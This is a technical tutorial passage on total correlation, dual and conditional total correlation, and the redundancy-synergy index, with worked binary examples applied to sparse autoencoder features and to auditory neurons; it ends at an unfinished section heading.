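# Total correlation, conditional total correlation and interaction information as measures of redundancy and synergy among learned units

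## Entropy, mutual information and binary units

Total correlation, conditional total correlation and interaction information are quantities from information theory, the branch of mathematics that treats information as a reduction in uncertainty and measures it in bits. Researchers use them to find out how far the parts of a trained neural network repeat the same information, and how far they carry information only in combination. These questions come up most in interpretability, which tries to explain a network by splitting it into pieces that a person can understand one at a time. This becomes difficult if the pieces overlap, or if some of them mean nothing on their own.

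The data form a table with one row per input, such as a photograph or a word in its context, and one column per unit. A unit is one component of what the network has learned, such as a single neuron. Each cell holds a unit's response to an input. The columns may repeat one another, complement one another or vary independently. If two columns agree in every row, one can be deleted without losing information. If a property of the inputs shows only in the combination of two columns, examining each column separately won't reveal it. If the columns are independent, knowing one doesn't help predict another.

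### Where the columns come from

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a long list of numbers at every layer, and each neuron accounts for one number on the list. Neurons make poor columns, though they are the obvious candidates, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic examined a small language model in which a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which the network may represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons.

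A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixture. It is a second, smaller network whose only task is to rewrite the first network's activations, the list of numbers x, as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. An encoder first computes a strength for every entry i:

f_i(x) = ReLU(W(x − b_d) + b_e)_i

W is a matrix of learned weights, b_d and b_e are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

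x̂ = b_d + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Each d_i is a fixed direction, a vector with as many entries as x, and a feature is the pair of a strength f_i(x) and its direction d_i. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x). The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises the features' total strength, so nearly all features are zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion samples from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

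In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. Each feature has its own learned threshold, below which its strength drops to zero, and the penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths. For the smallest model, they built dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features and aimed for 80 or 160 active features per token.

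A zero in the table means that a feature did not fire, but the network may still represent the property. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes two common complications. In splitting, one concept is spread over several features. In absorption, a specialised feature fires in place of a broader one on some inputs, so a feature for capital cities might stay silent on "Paris" because a feature for Paris fires instead.

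### Making a unit binary

Information theory is simplest for variables with few possible values. If we record only whether a unit fires, we get a binary unit, which takes the value 1 on inputs where it fires and 0 on all others.

Researchers use different thresholds to decide when a unit is firing. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, counts any activation strength above zero. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) requires a strength above 1. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) calibrates a separate threshold for each feature on 5 million tokens.

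What each row of the table represents is also a choice. Li and colleagues counted two features as occurring together if both fired anywhere within the same block of 256 tokens. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives each document one row, taking each feature's highest strength over the document's tokens and reducing it to present or absent. Two features that never fire on the same token can easily fire in the same document, so a pair of columns may be strongly dependent in one table and hardly dependent in another, even when both tables come from the same network and text.

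Reducing units to binary values discards their strength, which may matter. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) restricts feature strengths to 0 and 1 during training, out of concern that sparse autoencoders hide uninterpretable information in the exact strengths. Binary units make counting easy. A table of n binary units has at most 2ⁿ different rows, and the share of rows with a given pattern of ones and zeros estimates that pattern's probability.

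### Entropy

The entropy of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is before one looks:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

The entropy of a unit X is H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)), where the sum runs over the possible values x and p(x) is the probability of each. A binary unit that fires on exactly half of the inputs has an entropy of ½ · log₂ 2 + ½ · log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A unit that never fires or always fires has entropy 0. Sparse features have entropy close to 0 because they rarely fire. If 80 out of 16,000 features are active on each token, the average feature fires on one token in 200, and a binary unit with that firing rate has an entropy of only about 0.045 bits.

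Joint entropy applies the same formula to combinations of values:

H(X,Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂(1/p(x,y))

Two independent fair units produce four combinations, each with probability ¼, so their joint entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the sum of their separate entropies. Dependence makes the joint entropy smaller than that sum. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, illustrate this with two linked coins. Each lands heads half the time, but both show heads in 40% of throws and both show tails in another 40%, leaving 10% for each kind of mismatch. If heads means that a unit fires, the coins represent two units that agree on four inputs out of five. Their joint entropy is 2(0.4 · log₂ 2.5) + 2(0.1 · log₂ 10), or 1.72 bits (the tutorial prints 1.73).

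Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once one knows Y:

H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂(1/p(x|y)) = H(X,Y) − H(Y)

The conditional entropy of one unit given the other is 2 − 1 = 1 bit for independent fair units, so knowing one leaves the other as uncertain as before. For the linked coins it is 1.72 − 1 = 0.72 bits.

### Mutual information

The drop from 1 bit to 0.72 is what one coin reveals about the other, and this drop is the mutual information:

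I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

The linked coins share 0.28 bits, two independent coins share none, and two identical fair coins share one full bit. Mutual information is symmetric, never negative, and zero only if the two variables are independent. Unlike an ordinary correlation coefficient, it also detects nonlinear dependence, an advantage that Timme and Lapish stress.

Mutual information doesn't show whether one unit tends to fire with another or instead of it. Two fair coins share 0.28 bits if they agree in four throws out of five, and the same amount if they disagree in four out of five. A low value also doesn't always mean a weak relationship, because two variables can never share more than the smaller of their entropies. Two features that each fire on one token in 200, and always on the same tokens, are perfect duplicates but share only 0.045 bits, about a sixth of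 what the coins share.

Conditional mutual information asks how much X and Y still reveal about each other once a third variable Z is known:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

Suppose X and Y are independent binary units that each fire half the time, and Z is 1 whenever at least one of them fires. The mutual information between X and Y is 0 bits. Z is 1 in three quarters of cases, split equally among X firing alone, Y firing alone, and both firing. X fires in two thirds of these cases, so its entropy within them is 0.92 bits. If Y is silent, X must have fired, so no uncertainty about X remains. If Y fires, which happens in two thirds of these cases, X is equally likely to fire or stay silent and has 1 bit of entropy. The average remaining entropy is therefore 0.67 bits, so Y provides 0.25 bits of information about X. When Z is 0, both units are silent and Y provides no information about X. Because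 both units affect Z, knowing Z makes them informative about each other, with a conditional mutual information of ¾ × 0.25, or 0.19 bits.

Conditioning on a third variable can also reduce the information that two variables share. If three fair coins always land alike, any two share 1 bit, but they share 0 bits once the third is known. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008) states the general rule that conditioning on Z lowers the information between X and Y if Y and Z hold the same information about X (redundancy), and raises it if Y and Z are informative about X in combination (synergy).

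### Redundancy, synergy and disentanglement

Redundancy is information that two or more units each provide on their own. The simplest example is a pair of identical units. Suppose both fire exactly when a photograph shows a dog, and half the photographs do. Whether the photograph shows a dog is the label, a variable outside the set of units. Each unit alone provides the full bit of information about the label, and the two together still provide only one bit.

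Two units are redundant when they share information about a label, and they can carry equal amounts without sharing any. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) illustrates this with a label that has four equally likely values. Each of two units provides 1 bit about the label, but the bits differ, as when one unit separates the values 1 and 2 from 3 and 4 while the other separates odd from even. Together they provide 2 bits, so both are needed to identify the label.

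Synergy is information available only from several units read together. The standard example is the exclusive-or of two fair coin tosses, where the label is 1 if exactly one coin shows heads and 0 if the coins match. Given one coin, the label is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each coin alone supplies 0 bits about it. Both coins together determine the label, so they supply 1 bit. If the coins were units in a network, a researcher who examined each unit separately would conclude that neither was relevant to the label.

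A representation is disentangled if each unit stands for exactly one factor, meaning one of the underlying properties that vary in the data. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a one-to-one ideal for sparse autoencoders, in which no feature mixes unrelated concepts and no concept has several features. Real features can fail the first condition. In a sparse autoencoder that Levinson trained on the language model GPT-2 large, one feature fired on "too" in the sense of both "excessively" and "also". A second autoencoder, whose training penalised features that a small dictionary could easily reconstruct, had separate features for the two senses.

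Units can be disentangled, each representing its own concept cleanly, and still have dependent columns if their concepts tend to occur together in the data. Jiang and colleagues found an example in a sample of the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. Features for questions and answers tended to occur in the same documents as features for software. These documents were discussions in the style of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

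### Why a table of pairs is not enough

The usual first step with a table of units is to compare the columns two at a time. For binary units the common measure is the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to ones and zeros:

φ = (N₁₁ n − N_A N_B) / √(N_A (n − N_A) N_B (n − N_B))

Here n is the number of rows, N_A and N_B are the numbers of rows in which units A and B fire, and N₁₁ is the number in which both fire. The linked coins have a φ of 0.6. Levinson computed φ for every pair among 20,480 features, about 209 million pairs, and found an average size of roughly 0.002 in the ordinary autoencoder. Such a low average suggests that the dictionary's features are nearly independent, which is correct when they are considered in pairs.

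The exclusive-or shows how such a statement can mislead. Treat the label as a third column C:

| A | B | C | Share of rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | ¼ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | ¼ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ¼ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | ¼ |

In a table of 4,000 rows whose third column is the exclusive-or of the first two, every column fires 2,000 times and every pair of columns fires together 1,000 times. The numerator of φ is therefore 1,000 × 4,000 − 2,000 × 2,000 = 0 for all three pairs, and the mutual information of each pair is also 0. Three independent fair coins would give the same pairwise figures, yet here any two columns determine the third. The two cases differ only in the joint distribution of all three columns. Independent coins produce eight patterns and have a joint entropy of 3 bits, while the exclusive-or produces four patterns and has a joint entropy of 2 bits. Total correlation measures this shortfall,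 which is 1 bit here.

*Higher-Order Interactions and Their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence beyond Shannon-Information* (2022) concludes that a network of dots and lines can show only dependence between pairs, so a case like the exclusive-or needs a hypergraph, in which a single link can join three or more dots. Methods that group units by how often pairs fire together have the same limit. Li and colleagues compared five such measures, including φ, for clustering features. All five need only pairwise counts, so none of them could distinguish the exclusive-or from three independent coins.

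How often trained networks contain such an exclusive-or is a separate question, but sparse features seem less able to hide one completely from pairwise measures. C is uncorrelated with both A and B only if A and B each fire on half of all inputs. If they are independent and each fires on one token in 200, C fires almost whenever either of them does, and its φ with each is about 0.70. The pairwise table then contains two strong correlations, but these still do not show that A and B together determine C.

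## Total correlation

The total correlation of a group of units is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

TC(X₁; …; Xₙ) = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

Total correlation extends mutual information to groups of any size and equals it for two units. The exclusive-or triple has a total correlation of 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

Satosi Watanabe introduced total correlation in 1960, in the IBM Journal of Research and Development. Others later derived it again, and Austin (2018) complains in *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures* that they gave it a new name each time. *Cumulants of multiinformation density in the case of a multivariate normal distribution* (2019) traces "multivariate constraint" to Garner in 1962. Timme, Alford and colleagues (2011), in *Multivariate information measures*, also list "multi-information", "integration" and "spatial stochastic interaction".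 All these names refer to the formula above.

### Distance from independence

Total correlation also measures how far the units are from being independent. If they were independent, the probability of any pattern x would be the product of the units' own probabilities, p(x₁) · … · p(xₙ). The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the true probabilities with these products:

TC = Σ p(x) log₂ [ p(x) / (p(x₁) · … · p(xₙ)) ]

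In the exclusive-or triple, each unit fires half the time, so each of the eight possible patterns would have probability ⅛ if the units were independent. Only four patterns occur, each with probability ¼, which is twice the probability under independence. The log ratio is log₂ 2 = 1 for each of these four patterns, so its average, the total correlation, is 1 bit, as before.

The two definitions always agree. The logarithm of a quotient is a difference, which splits the sum into two parts. One part, Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is minus the joint entropy. The other contains a term Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(xᵢ)) for each unit i. Since log₂(1/p(xᵢ)) depends only on the value of unit i, summing p(x) over the values of all the other units leaves Σ p(xᵢ) log₂(1/p(xᵢ)), the entropy of unit i.

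A single pattern can contribute a negative amount to the total correlation. If the linked coins from the previous section were independent, each pattern would have probability 0.25. Each matching pattern actually has probability 0.4, and each mismatched pattern has probability 0.1. Before weighting by probability, a match therefore contributes +0.68 bits and a mismatch contributes −1.32 bits. The weighted average is 0.28 bits, which is the mutual information of the coins.

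The average itself is never negative. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log₂(product/p) can't exceed the logarithm of the average of product/p. That second average is the total probability that the product distribution gives to the patterns that occur, which is at most 1, and log₂ 1 = 0. Reversing the sign gives TC ≥ 0, with equality only if every pattern's probability equals its product, which means the units are jointly independent. Pairwise independence is not enough. *Auto-Encoding Total Correlation Explanation* (Gao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2018) applies this criterion to learned representations, using total correlation both to characterise disentanglement and as a training penalty.

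### Bits lost to separate codes

Total correlation is the average number of extra bits per row needed to store the table of units with the best separate code for each column instead of the best single code for whole rows. The best code uses log₂(1/p) bits for a pattern of probability p, so common patterns get short codes. Fractional lengths are possible as averages when many rows are encoded together. A row takes Σ log₂(1/p(xᵢ)) bits with separate codes and log₂(1/p(x)) bits with a single code, and the difference is the logarithm in the divergence formula. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same interpretation in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits.

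Encoding 4,000 rows of the exclusive-or triple takes 12,000 bits with a separate code for each column and 8,000 with a joint code, because any two columns determine the third. Three identical fair units also take 12,000 bits with separate codes, but only 4,000 with a joint code. These totals exclude the description of the code itself, which can be long. A joint code for 20 binary units, for example, may have to cover more than a million patterns.

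### Adding one unit at a time

Joint entropy can be built up unit by unit: start with the entropy of X₁, add what remains uncertain about X₂ once X₁ is known, and so on. Substituting this into the definition turns each term into H(Xᵢ) − H(Xᵢ | X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁), which is a mutual information. Total correlation is therefore a chain:

TC = I(X₂; X₁) + I(X₃; X₁, X₂) + … + I(Xₙ; X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

For the exclusive-or, the terms are 0 and 1, because B reveals nothing about A, but A and B together determine C. For three identical fair units, both terms are 1.

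The sum is the same in any order, but the individual terms can change. If A and B are identical fair binary units and C is independent of them, the terms are 1 and 0 bits in the order A, B, C, but 0 and 1 in the order A, C, B. The shared bit is counted at whichever duplicate comes later, so a large term doesn't show that its unit is the superfluous one. Estimates of the sum can also depend on the order, even though its exact value does not. Yu, Alesiani and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Dependence with Matrix-based Entropy Functional*, object to estimators that add variables one at a time for this reason, and n variables have n! orders.

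No term in the chain is negative, so adding a unit to a group can't lower its total correlation. The total correlations of independent groups add up. Ten independent pairs of identical fair units have a total correlation of 10 bits, and so do eleven copies of a single fair unit. These properties make raw values hard to compare between dictionaries of different sizes.

Austin proves that replacing each variable with a function of that variable alone can't increase total correlation. Recording only whether a unit fires is such a function, so the total correlation of the binary units is a lower bound on that of the original strengths. For example, two features might fire independently but always have the same strength when both fire. Their binary units would have a total correlation of 0, although their strengths are dependent.

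The largest possible value follows from the fact that a group is at least as uncertain as its most uncertain member:

TC ≤ Σ H(Xᵢ) − max H(Xᵢ)

Total correlation reaches its upper limit only if the unit with the largest entropy determines all the others. For n binary units the limit is at most n − 1 bits, which identical units reach if they are active half the time. Binary units with different firing rates usually can't reach their limit, because one binary unit determines another non-constant one only if the two are always equal or always opposite.

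### Does it measure redundancy?

*A Hierarchical Decomposition of Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2025) states that total correlation "measures the redundancy among the variables". Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025), in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, define redundancy as divergence from independence, with total correlation as one version of it. Three small cases test whether total correlation measures redundancy in the narrower sense of information that several units each provide on their own.

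Three independent fair units have a total correlation of 3 − 3 = 0 bits, and three identical ones have 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The exclusive-or triple has 1 bit, which is pure synergy because no unit in it provides any information about another. Two identical fair units plus an independent third also have 1 bit, but it is pure redundancy.

The disagreement is partly about the word "redundant". The exclusive-or triple is redundant in the coding sense, since any column can be recovered from the other two. But its 1 bit of total correlation doesn't mean that two units duplicate each other, because no pair does. Total correlation measures all dependence in the group, redundant and synergistic together. Timme and colleagues reach the same conclusion: it picks up relationships among two variables, three variables and so on, but doesn't separate these levels.

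### Dual total correlation

A companion quantity, which Te Sun Han introduced in 1978, has different values for these cases. Dual total correlation is the joint entropy minus what remains uncertain about each unit when all the others are known:

DTC(X₁; …; Xₙ) = H(X₁, …, Xₙ) − Σ H(Xᵢ | all other units)

Each subtracted term is information that only one unit holds. The remainder is the part of the joint entropy that is not exclusive to any one unit. For a pair, it is again the mutual information. In *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019) call this remainder shared randomness, and describe total correlation as the strength of the constraints that act on several variables at once.

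Three identical fair units have a joint entropy of 1 bit, and the others determine each one, so their dual total correlation is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Any two units in the exclusive-or triple also determine the third, but the joint entropy is 2 bits, so the dual total correlation is 2 bits. The identical units have one bit of randomness and two constraints that make the other two match the first, while the exclusive-or triple has two bits of randomness and one constraint.

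| Three units | Joint entropy | Total correlation | Dual total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Two identical, one independent | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Third fires if exactly one of the others does | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Third fires only if both others do | 2 | 0.81 | 1 |
| All identical | 1 | 2 | 1 |

All three units fire on half of inputs in every row except the fourth, where the first two do so independently of each other and the third fires on a quarter of inputs. Timme and colleagues computed the same values for the fourth row and for the exclusive-or.

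The gap between total correlation and dual total correlation widens with more units. Among n identical fair units, total correlation is n − 1 bits and dual total correlation is 1 bit. If n − 1 units are fair and independent and the last records whether an odd number of them fired, total correlation is 1 bit and dual total correlation is n − 1 bits. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2018) note in *Maximizing Multivariate Information with Error-Correcting Codes* that the first arrangement maximises total correlation and the second maximises dual total correlation. For four binary units, each maximum is 3 bits. Austin shows that neither quantity can exceed n − 1 times the other, and both arrangements reach this limit.

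The odd-even rule also shows that dual total correlation can depend heavily on a single unit. With 100 units, replacing one column with independent coin tosses lowers dual total correlation from 99 bits to 0 and total correlation from 1 bit to 0. For 100 copies, the same replacement lowers total correlation from 99 bits to 98.

Comparing total correlation with dual total correlation therefore gives a hint about the kind of dependence, and their difference, the O-information, quantifies the comparison. However, different kinds of dependence can have the same O-information. *Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information* (2016) constructs two distributions over three four-valued variables, one with only pairwise links and the other with only three-way links. If each variable is written as two binary units, the pairwise distribution consists of three separate pairs of identical fair units,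 and the three-way distribution consists of an exclusive-or triple and a separate triple of identical units. Both distributions have a total correlation of 3 bits and a dual total correlation of 3 bits, so their O-information is zero. In the three-way distribution, this is because the synergy of the exclusive-or triple cancels the redundancy of the identical units.

### Rare units

Two identical fair coins have a total correlation of 1 bit. Two identical units that each fire on 1% of inputs have a total correlation equal to the entropy of one of them:

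0.01 · log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99 · log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.066 + 0.014 ≈ 0.081 bits

Two fair coins that agree in two throws out of three have a total correlation of 0.082 bits, almost the same as the rare duplicates, although φ is 0.33 for the coins and 1 for the duplicates. Perfect duplicates with a firing rate of one in a thousand have a total correlation of only 0.011 bits. For low firing rates r, the total correlation of perfect duplicates is close to r · log₂(2.718/r), so it shrinks almost in proportion to the rate.

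Bi and colleagues describe total correlation as highly sensitive to rare but strong dependencies, which is consistent with these small numbers. The two rare units fire together 100 times as often as independent units would, and log₂ 100 is 6.6 bits. The 1% of inputs on which they fire therefore supply 82% of the total correlation, but the total is small because these inputs are so few. Bi and colleagues also offer an alternative that averages squared deviations from independence instead of logarithms, and they call it less sensitive to such cases. For two binary units, however, it equals φ²/2, which is ½ for both rare and fair duplicates. For the 1% pair, the inputs on which both fire supply 98% of it.

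Total correlation is close to zero for rarely active units that never fire together. Two units that each fire on 1% of inputs, and never on the same one, have a total correlation of about 0.00015 bits, some 550 times less than two duplicates. Independent units with these firing rates would fire together on only one input in 10,000, so never firing together is almost the same as being independent. This matters for sparse autoencoders because of absorption, where a general feature stops firing on inputs that a more specific feature covers. Suppose a feature for animals fires on 2% of inputs and a feature for dogs fires on half of those. The two have a total correlation of 0.061 bits. If the animal feature then stops firing on dogs, the total correlation falls to 0.00015 bits, even though the two concepts are still related.

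Total correlation is also tiny when units rarely fire and are weakly connected. Timme and colleagues simulated three nodes that each fire spontaneously 2% of the time, with connections that give a firing node a 10% chance of making its target fire. Total correlation was 0.0032 bits with one connection, between 0.0062 and 0.0068 with two, and 0.0100 with three. It rose with the number of connections, so the ordering is informative even though the values are tiny.

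### Normalised versions

A raw value of 0.08 bits can thus mean perfect duplication or a loose association. *NMINE* (2026) describes this difficulty for mutual information in general. The usual remedy is to divide by one of the variables' entropies or a combination of them. The choice of divisor matters for unequal units, but for identical units it makes no difference apart from a factor of two in one version. The table applies six divisors to two identical units that fire on 1% of inputs, and to the dog and animal features before absorption.

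| Mutual information divided by | Identical units | Dog and animal |
|---|---|---|
| the smaller entropy | 1 | 0.75 |
| the geometric mean of the entropies | 1 | 0.57 |
| the average entropy | 1 | 0.55 |
| the larger entropy | 1 | 0.43 |
| the joint entropy | 1 | 0.38 |
| the sum of the entropies | 0.5 | 0.27 |

Dividing by the smaller entropy shows how close the pair is to the upper bound. The pair reaches only 0.75, even though every dog input is also an animal input, because the two firing rates differ. Dividing by the joint entropy gives the fraction of the pair's total uncertainty that the two units share. According to *Mutual information-entropy plane* (2026), the geometric mean strongly penalises pairs with one large and one small entropy. In the table, the average, the larger entropy and the joint entropy all penalise such pairs more than the geometric mean does.

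*A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience* (2013) describes an asymmetric measure, the uncertainty coefficient I(X;Y)/H(X), which is the fraction of the uncertainty about X that Y removes. Knowing whether the animal feature fires removes 75% of the uncertainty about the dog feature, while the dog feature removes only 43% of the uncertainty about the animal feature. This imbalance is a sign of nesting, and symmetric versions can't show it because they give the same value in both directions.

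For larger groups, Yu and colleagues divide total correlation by its upper bound, the sum of the entropies minus the largest one. The result ranges from 0 for independent units to 1 when one unit determines all the others, whatever the firing rate. Three identical units score 1 and the exclusive-or triple scores ½. Yu and colleagues also divide dual total correlation by the joint entropy, but this removes a useful distinction, because the raw values of 1 bit for the copies and 2 bits for the exclusive-or both become 1.

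Normalising also hides how much information the units share. Two duplicates that fire on one input in 10,000 have the same normalised value as two that fire on half of all inputs, though deleting one of the frequent pair removes hundreds of times as many redundant bits. A small divisor also magnifies sampling error. If two unrelated units each fire once in a sample and happen to fire on the same input, their columns are identical and the normalised value is 1.

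## Conditional total correlation

Two units that both detect dogs tend to fire together because photographs of dogs activate both. Their total correlation is positive, but it doesn't reveal whether anything besides dogs links them. To find out, one can separate the photographs that show a dog from those that don't, calculate the total correlation within each set, and average the two values in proportion to the size of the sets. The result is the conditional total correlation. For a group of units Z = (Z₁, …, Zₙ) and a label Y:

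TC(Z|Y) = Σ p(y) TC(Z | Y = y) = Σ H(Zᵢ|Y) − H(Z|Y)

The first sum runs over the values of the label and the second over the units. The two expressions are equal because conditional entropy is an average over the label's values.

Total correlation within one label value can't be negative, so the average is zero only if every label value that occurs has zero total correlation. Then p(z₁, …, zₙ|y) = p(z₁|y) · … · p(zₙ|y) for each of those values, and the units are independent given the label.

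The average over classes can hide a strong dependence in a rare class. Suppose two units are identical and fire half the time within a class that makes up one input in a thousand, and are independent within every other class. The rare class has a total correlation of 1 bit but adds only 0.001 bits to the average, so listing the value for each class is also useful.

### Three binary cases

**Two noisy copies of a label.** Suppose half of all photographs show a dog, and each of two units fires on 90% of the dog photographs and 10% of the others, with independent mistakes. Both units fire on 41% of photographs, neither fires on another 41%, and each kind of mismatch makes up 9%. The joint entropy is 1.68 bits and each unit's entropy is 1 bit, so the total correlation is 2 − 1.68 = 0.32 bits. Among the dog photographs, both units fire on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so they are independent there. They are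 also independent among the other photographs, so the conditional total correlation given the label is 0, which means the label accounts for all of the dependence.

**Two independent units and an OR.** Conditioning can also create dependence. Suppose one unit fires for cats and another for dogs, independently and on half of the photographs each, and the label is 1 if a photograph shows a cat, a dog or both. The total correlation of the units is 0, but their conditional total correlation given the label is 0.189 bits. For two units, conditional total correlation equals conditional mutual information, so this is the earlier example of two independent units and their OR. The dependence comes entirely from grouping the photographs by a label that both animals affect.

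When the units fire rarely, the conditional total correlation can be small even though the units depend strongly on each other within one class. If each unit fires on one input in 200, it is about 0.01 bits averaged over all inputs but about 0.98 bits among inputs with label 1, where one unit almost always fires exactly when the other doesn't.

Suppose two independent factors are each present half the time: S₁, whether an object is round, and S₂, whether it is red. Unit Z₁ fires for round objects, and unit Z₂ fires for objects that are round or red but not both. Z₁ and Z₂ are independent, so their total correlation is 0 even though Z₂ mixes the two factors. Given S₂, however, each unit determines the other, because Z₂ fires exactly when Z₁ does among objects that aren't red and exactly when Z₁ doesn't among red objects.

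| Condition | Total correlation of Z₁ and Z₂ |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| S₁ (round) | 0 |
| S₂ (red) | 1 |
| S₁ and S₂ | 0 |

Conditioning on S₁ doesn't reveal the mixed unit, because Z₁ is then constant, and a constant is independent of every other variable. Conditioning on both factors makes both units constant, so their conditional total correlation is again zero.

The cat and dog units and the round and red units both have zero total correlation and positive conditional total correlation, but they differ in the kind of variable conditioned on. If the factors are independent and each unit is determined by only one of them, then a group with zero total correlation also has zero total correlation given any single factor. So when the factors are independent, a positive value given S₂ proves that some unit mixes factors. This argument doesn't apply to "cat or dog", which depends on both of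 the properties that the units represent. It also fails if the factors are correlated, as they often are in the data of trained models.

A conditional total correlation of zero also does not prove that each unit represents a single factor. Suppose S₁, S₂ and S₃ are independent factors, Z₁ fires when exactly one of S₁ and S₂ is present, and Z₂ copies S₃. The two units are independent no matter which of the three factors we condition on. Conditional total correlation does not reveal that Z₁ mixes two factors, because it can expose a mixed unit only through that unit's dependence on another unit in the group.

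### What to condition on

Conditioning on a class label tests whether units share information beyond the class. Conditioning on a known factor tests for mixing, but it requires a record of that factor for every input, which is easiest to get with artificial data. A third option is to condition on a hidden cause that an algorithm infers from the units.

Conditioning on the input is usually uninformative. In a deterministic network the input fixes every unit, so every entropy given the input is zero and so is the conditional total correlation, however useful the units are. Conditioning on any label that identifies a single row, such as a file name, has the same effect. Standard variational autoencoders, which compress an input into a few noisy numbers and then rebuild it, aren't deterministic, but their total correlation given the input is also zero by design. As Gao and colleagues note, they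 add noise to each latent variable separately, so the variables are independent given the input. The variables can still be strongly dependent across inputs.

Unlike units whose output is fixed by their input, nerve cells respond differently when an experimenter repeats the same sound. Two cells may fluctuate together across these repeats, and conditional total correlation given the stimulus measures that shared fluctuation. Neuroscientists were therefore among the first to compare total correlation with and without conditioning on the stimulus.

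### The identity and the redundancy-synergy index

The difference between the two quantities follows from their definitions:

TC(Z) − TC(Z|Y) = [Σ H(Zᵢ) − H(Z)] − [Σ H(Zᵢ|Y) − H(Z|Y)]

Grouping the terms for single units together, and the joint terms together, gives

TC(Z) − TC(Z|Y) = Σ [H(Zᵢ) − H(Zᵢ|Y)] − [H(Z) − H(Z|Y)]

Each bracket is now a mutual information:

TC(Z) − TC(Z|Y) = Σ I(Zᵢ;Y) − I(Z;Y)

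The right-hand side is the redundancy-synergy index, the sum of the information each unit carries about the label individually minus the information all the units carry about it jointly. The index is positive when several units repeat the same information, because the sum counts it several times, and negative when information appears only in combination, because the sum omits it. For two units the index is I(Z₁;Z₂) − I(Z₁;Z₂|Y), which is the interaction information of the units and the label under the sign convention where positive values mean redundancy.

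| Units and label | TC(Z) | TC(Z) given Y | Sum of I(Zᵢ;Y) | I(Z;Y) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two noisy dog units; "dog" | 0.32 | 0 | 1.06 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Cat unit and dog unit; "cat or dog" | 0 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| Round unit and mixed unit; "red" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Timme and colleagues consider a label that is 1 only if both units fire, which is the middle row's case with ones and zeros exchanged, and report the same mutual informations. Their index is +0.19 because they define both the index and interaction information with the opposite sign.

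The sign often causes confusion because papers define it differently. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, define the index as above, so positive values mean redundancy. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) subtracts in the opposite order, so positive values mean synergy. Chechik, Globerson and colleagues also use this opposite order in *Group Redundancy Measures Reveal Redundancy Reduction in the Auditory Pathway*, which introduced the index for groups of neurons.

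Chechik and colleagues also derived the identity and interpreted both terms of the difference. They take total correlation across all stimuli as the redundancy, since it reflects cells that respond to the same stimuli, and total correlation within a stimulus as the synergy, since it reflects connections between the cells. These interpretations don't hold in general. Suppose a unit responds correctly to 90% of dog photographs and 90% of others, and a second unit is an exact duplicate. The duplicate adds no information about the label, so there is no synergy. Yet the conditional total correlation is 0.47 bits, because the units still make the same mistakes once the label is known. Total correlation is 1 bit and includes the same 0.47 bits, which cancel in the difference. This leaves an index of 0.53 bits, the information that one of the units carries about the label. Only the difference measures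 the balance of redundancy and synergy about Y.

Chechik and colleagues recorded 16 cells in the inferior colliculus, an early station of the auditory pathway, and 19 cells in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised cats while playing sounds based on birdsong. They didn't record the cells at the same time, so they couldn't observe the dependence within a stimulus and assumed it to be zero. This assumption reduces the index to the total correlation. It also makes estimation far easier because 19 binary cells then require only 19 probabilities per stimulus instead of 524,287. The cortical cells carried much less information about short stretches of sound than the colliculus cells did, but their information added up almost linearly across cells, whereas the colliculus cells were markedly redundant. With this way of coding the sounds, the redundancy became significant only in groups of more than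 ten cells, so a study of pairs would have missed it.

The assumption is the weak point, and Chechik and colleagues themselves call the experimental evidence for it mixed. Researchers who study artificial networks don't need it, because they can record every unit on every input and calculate the conditional term.

### Correlation explained

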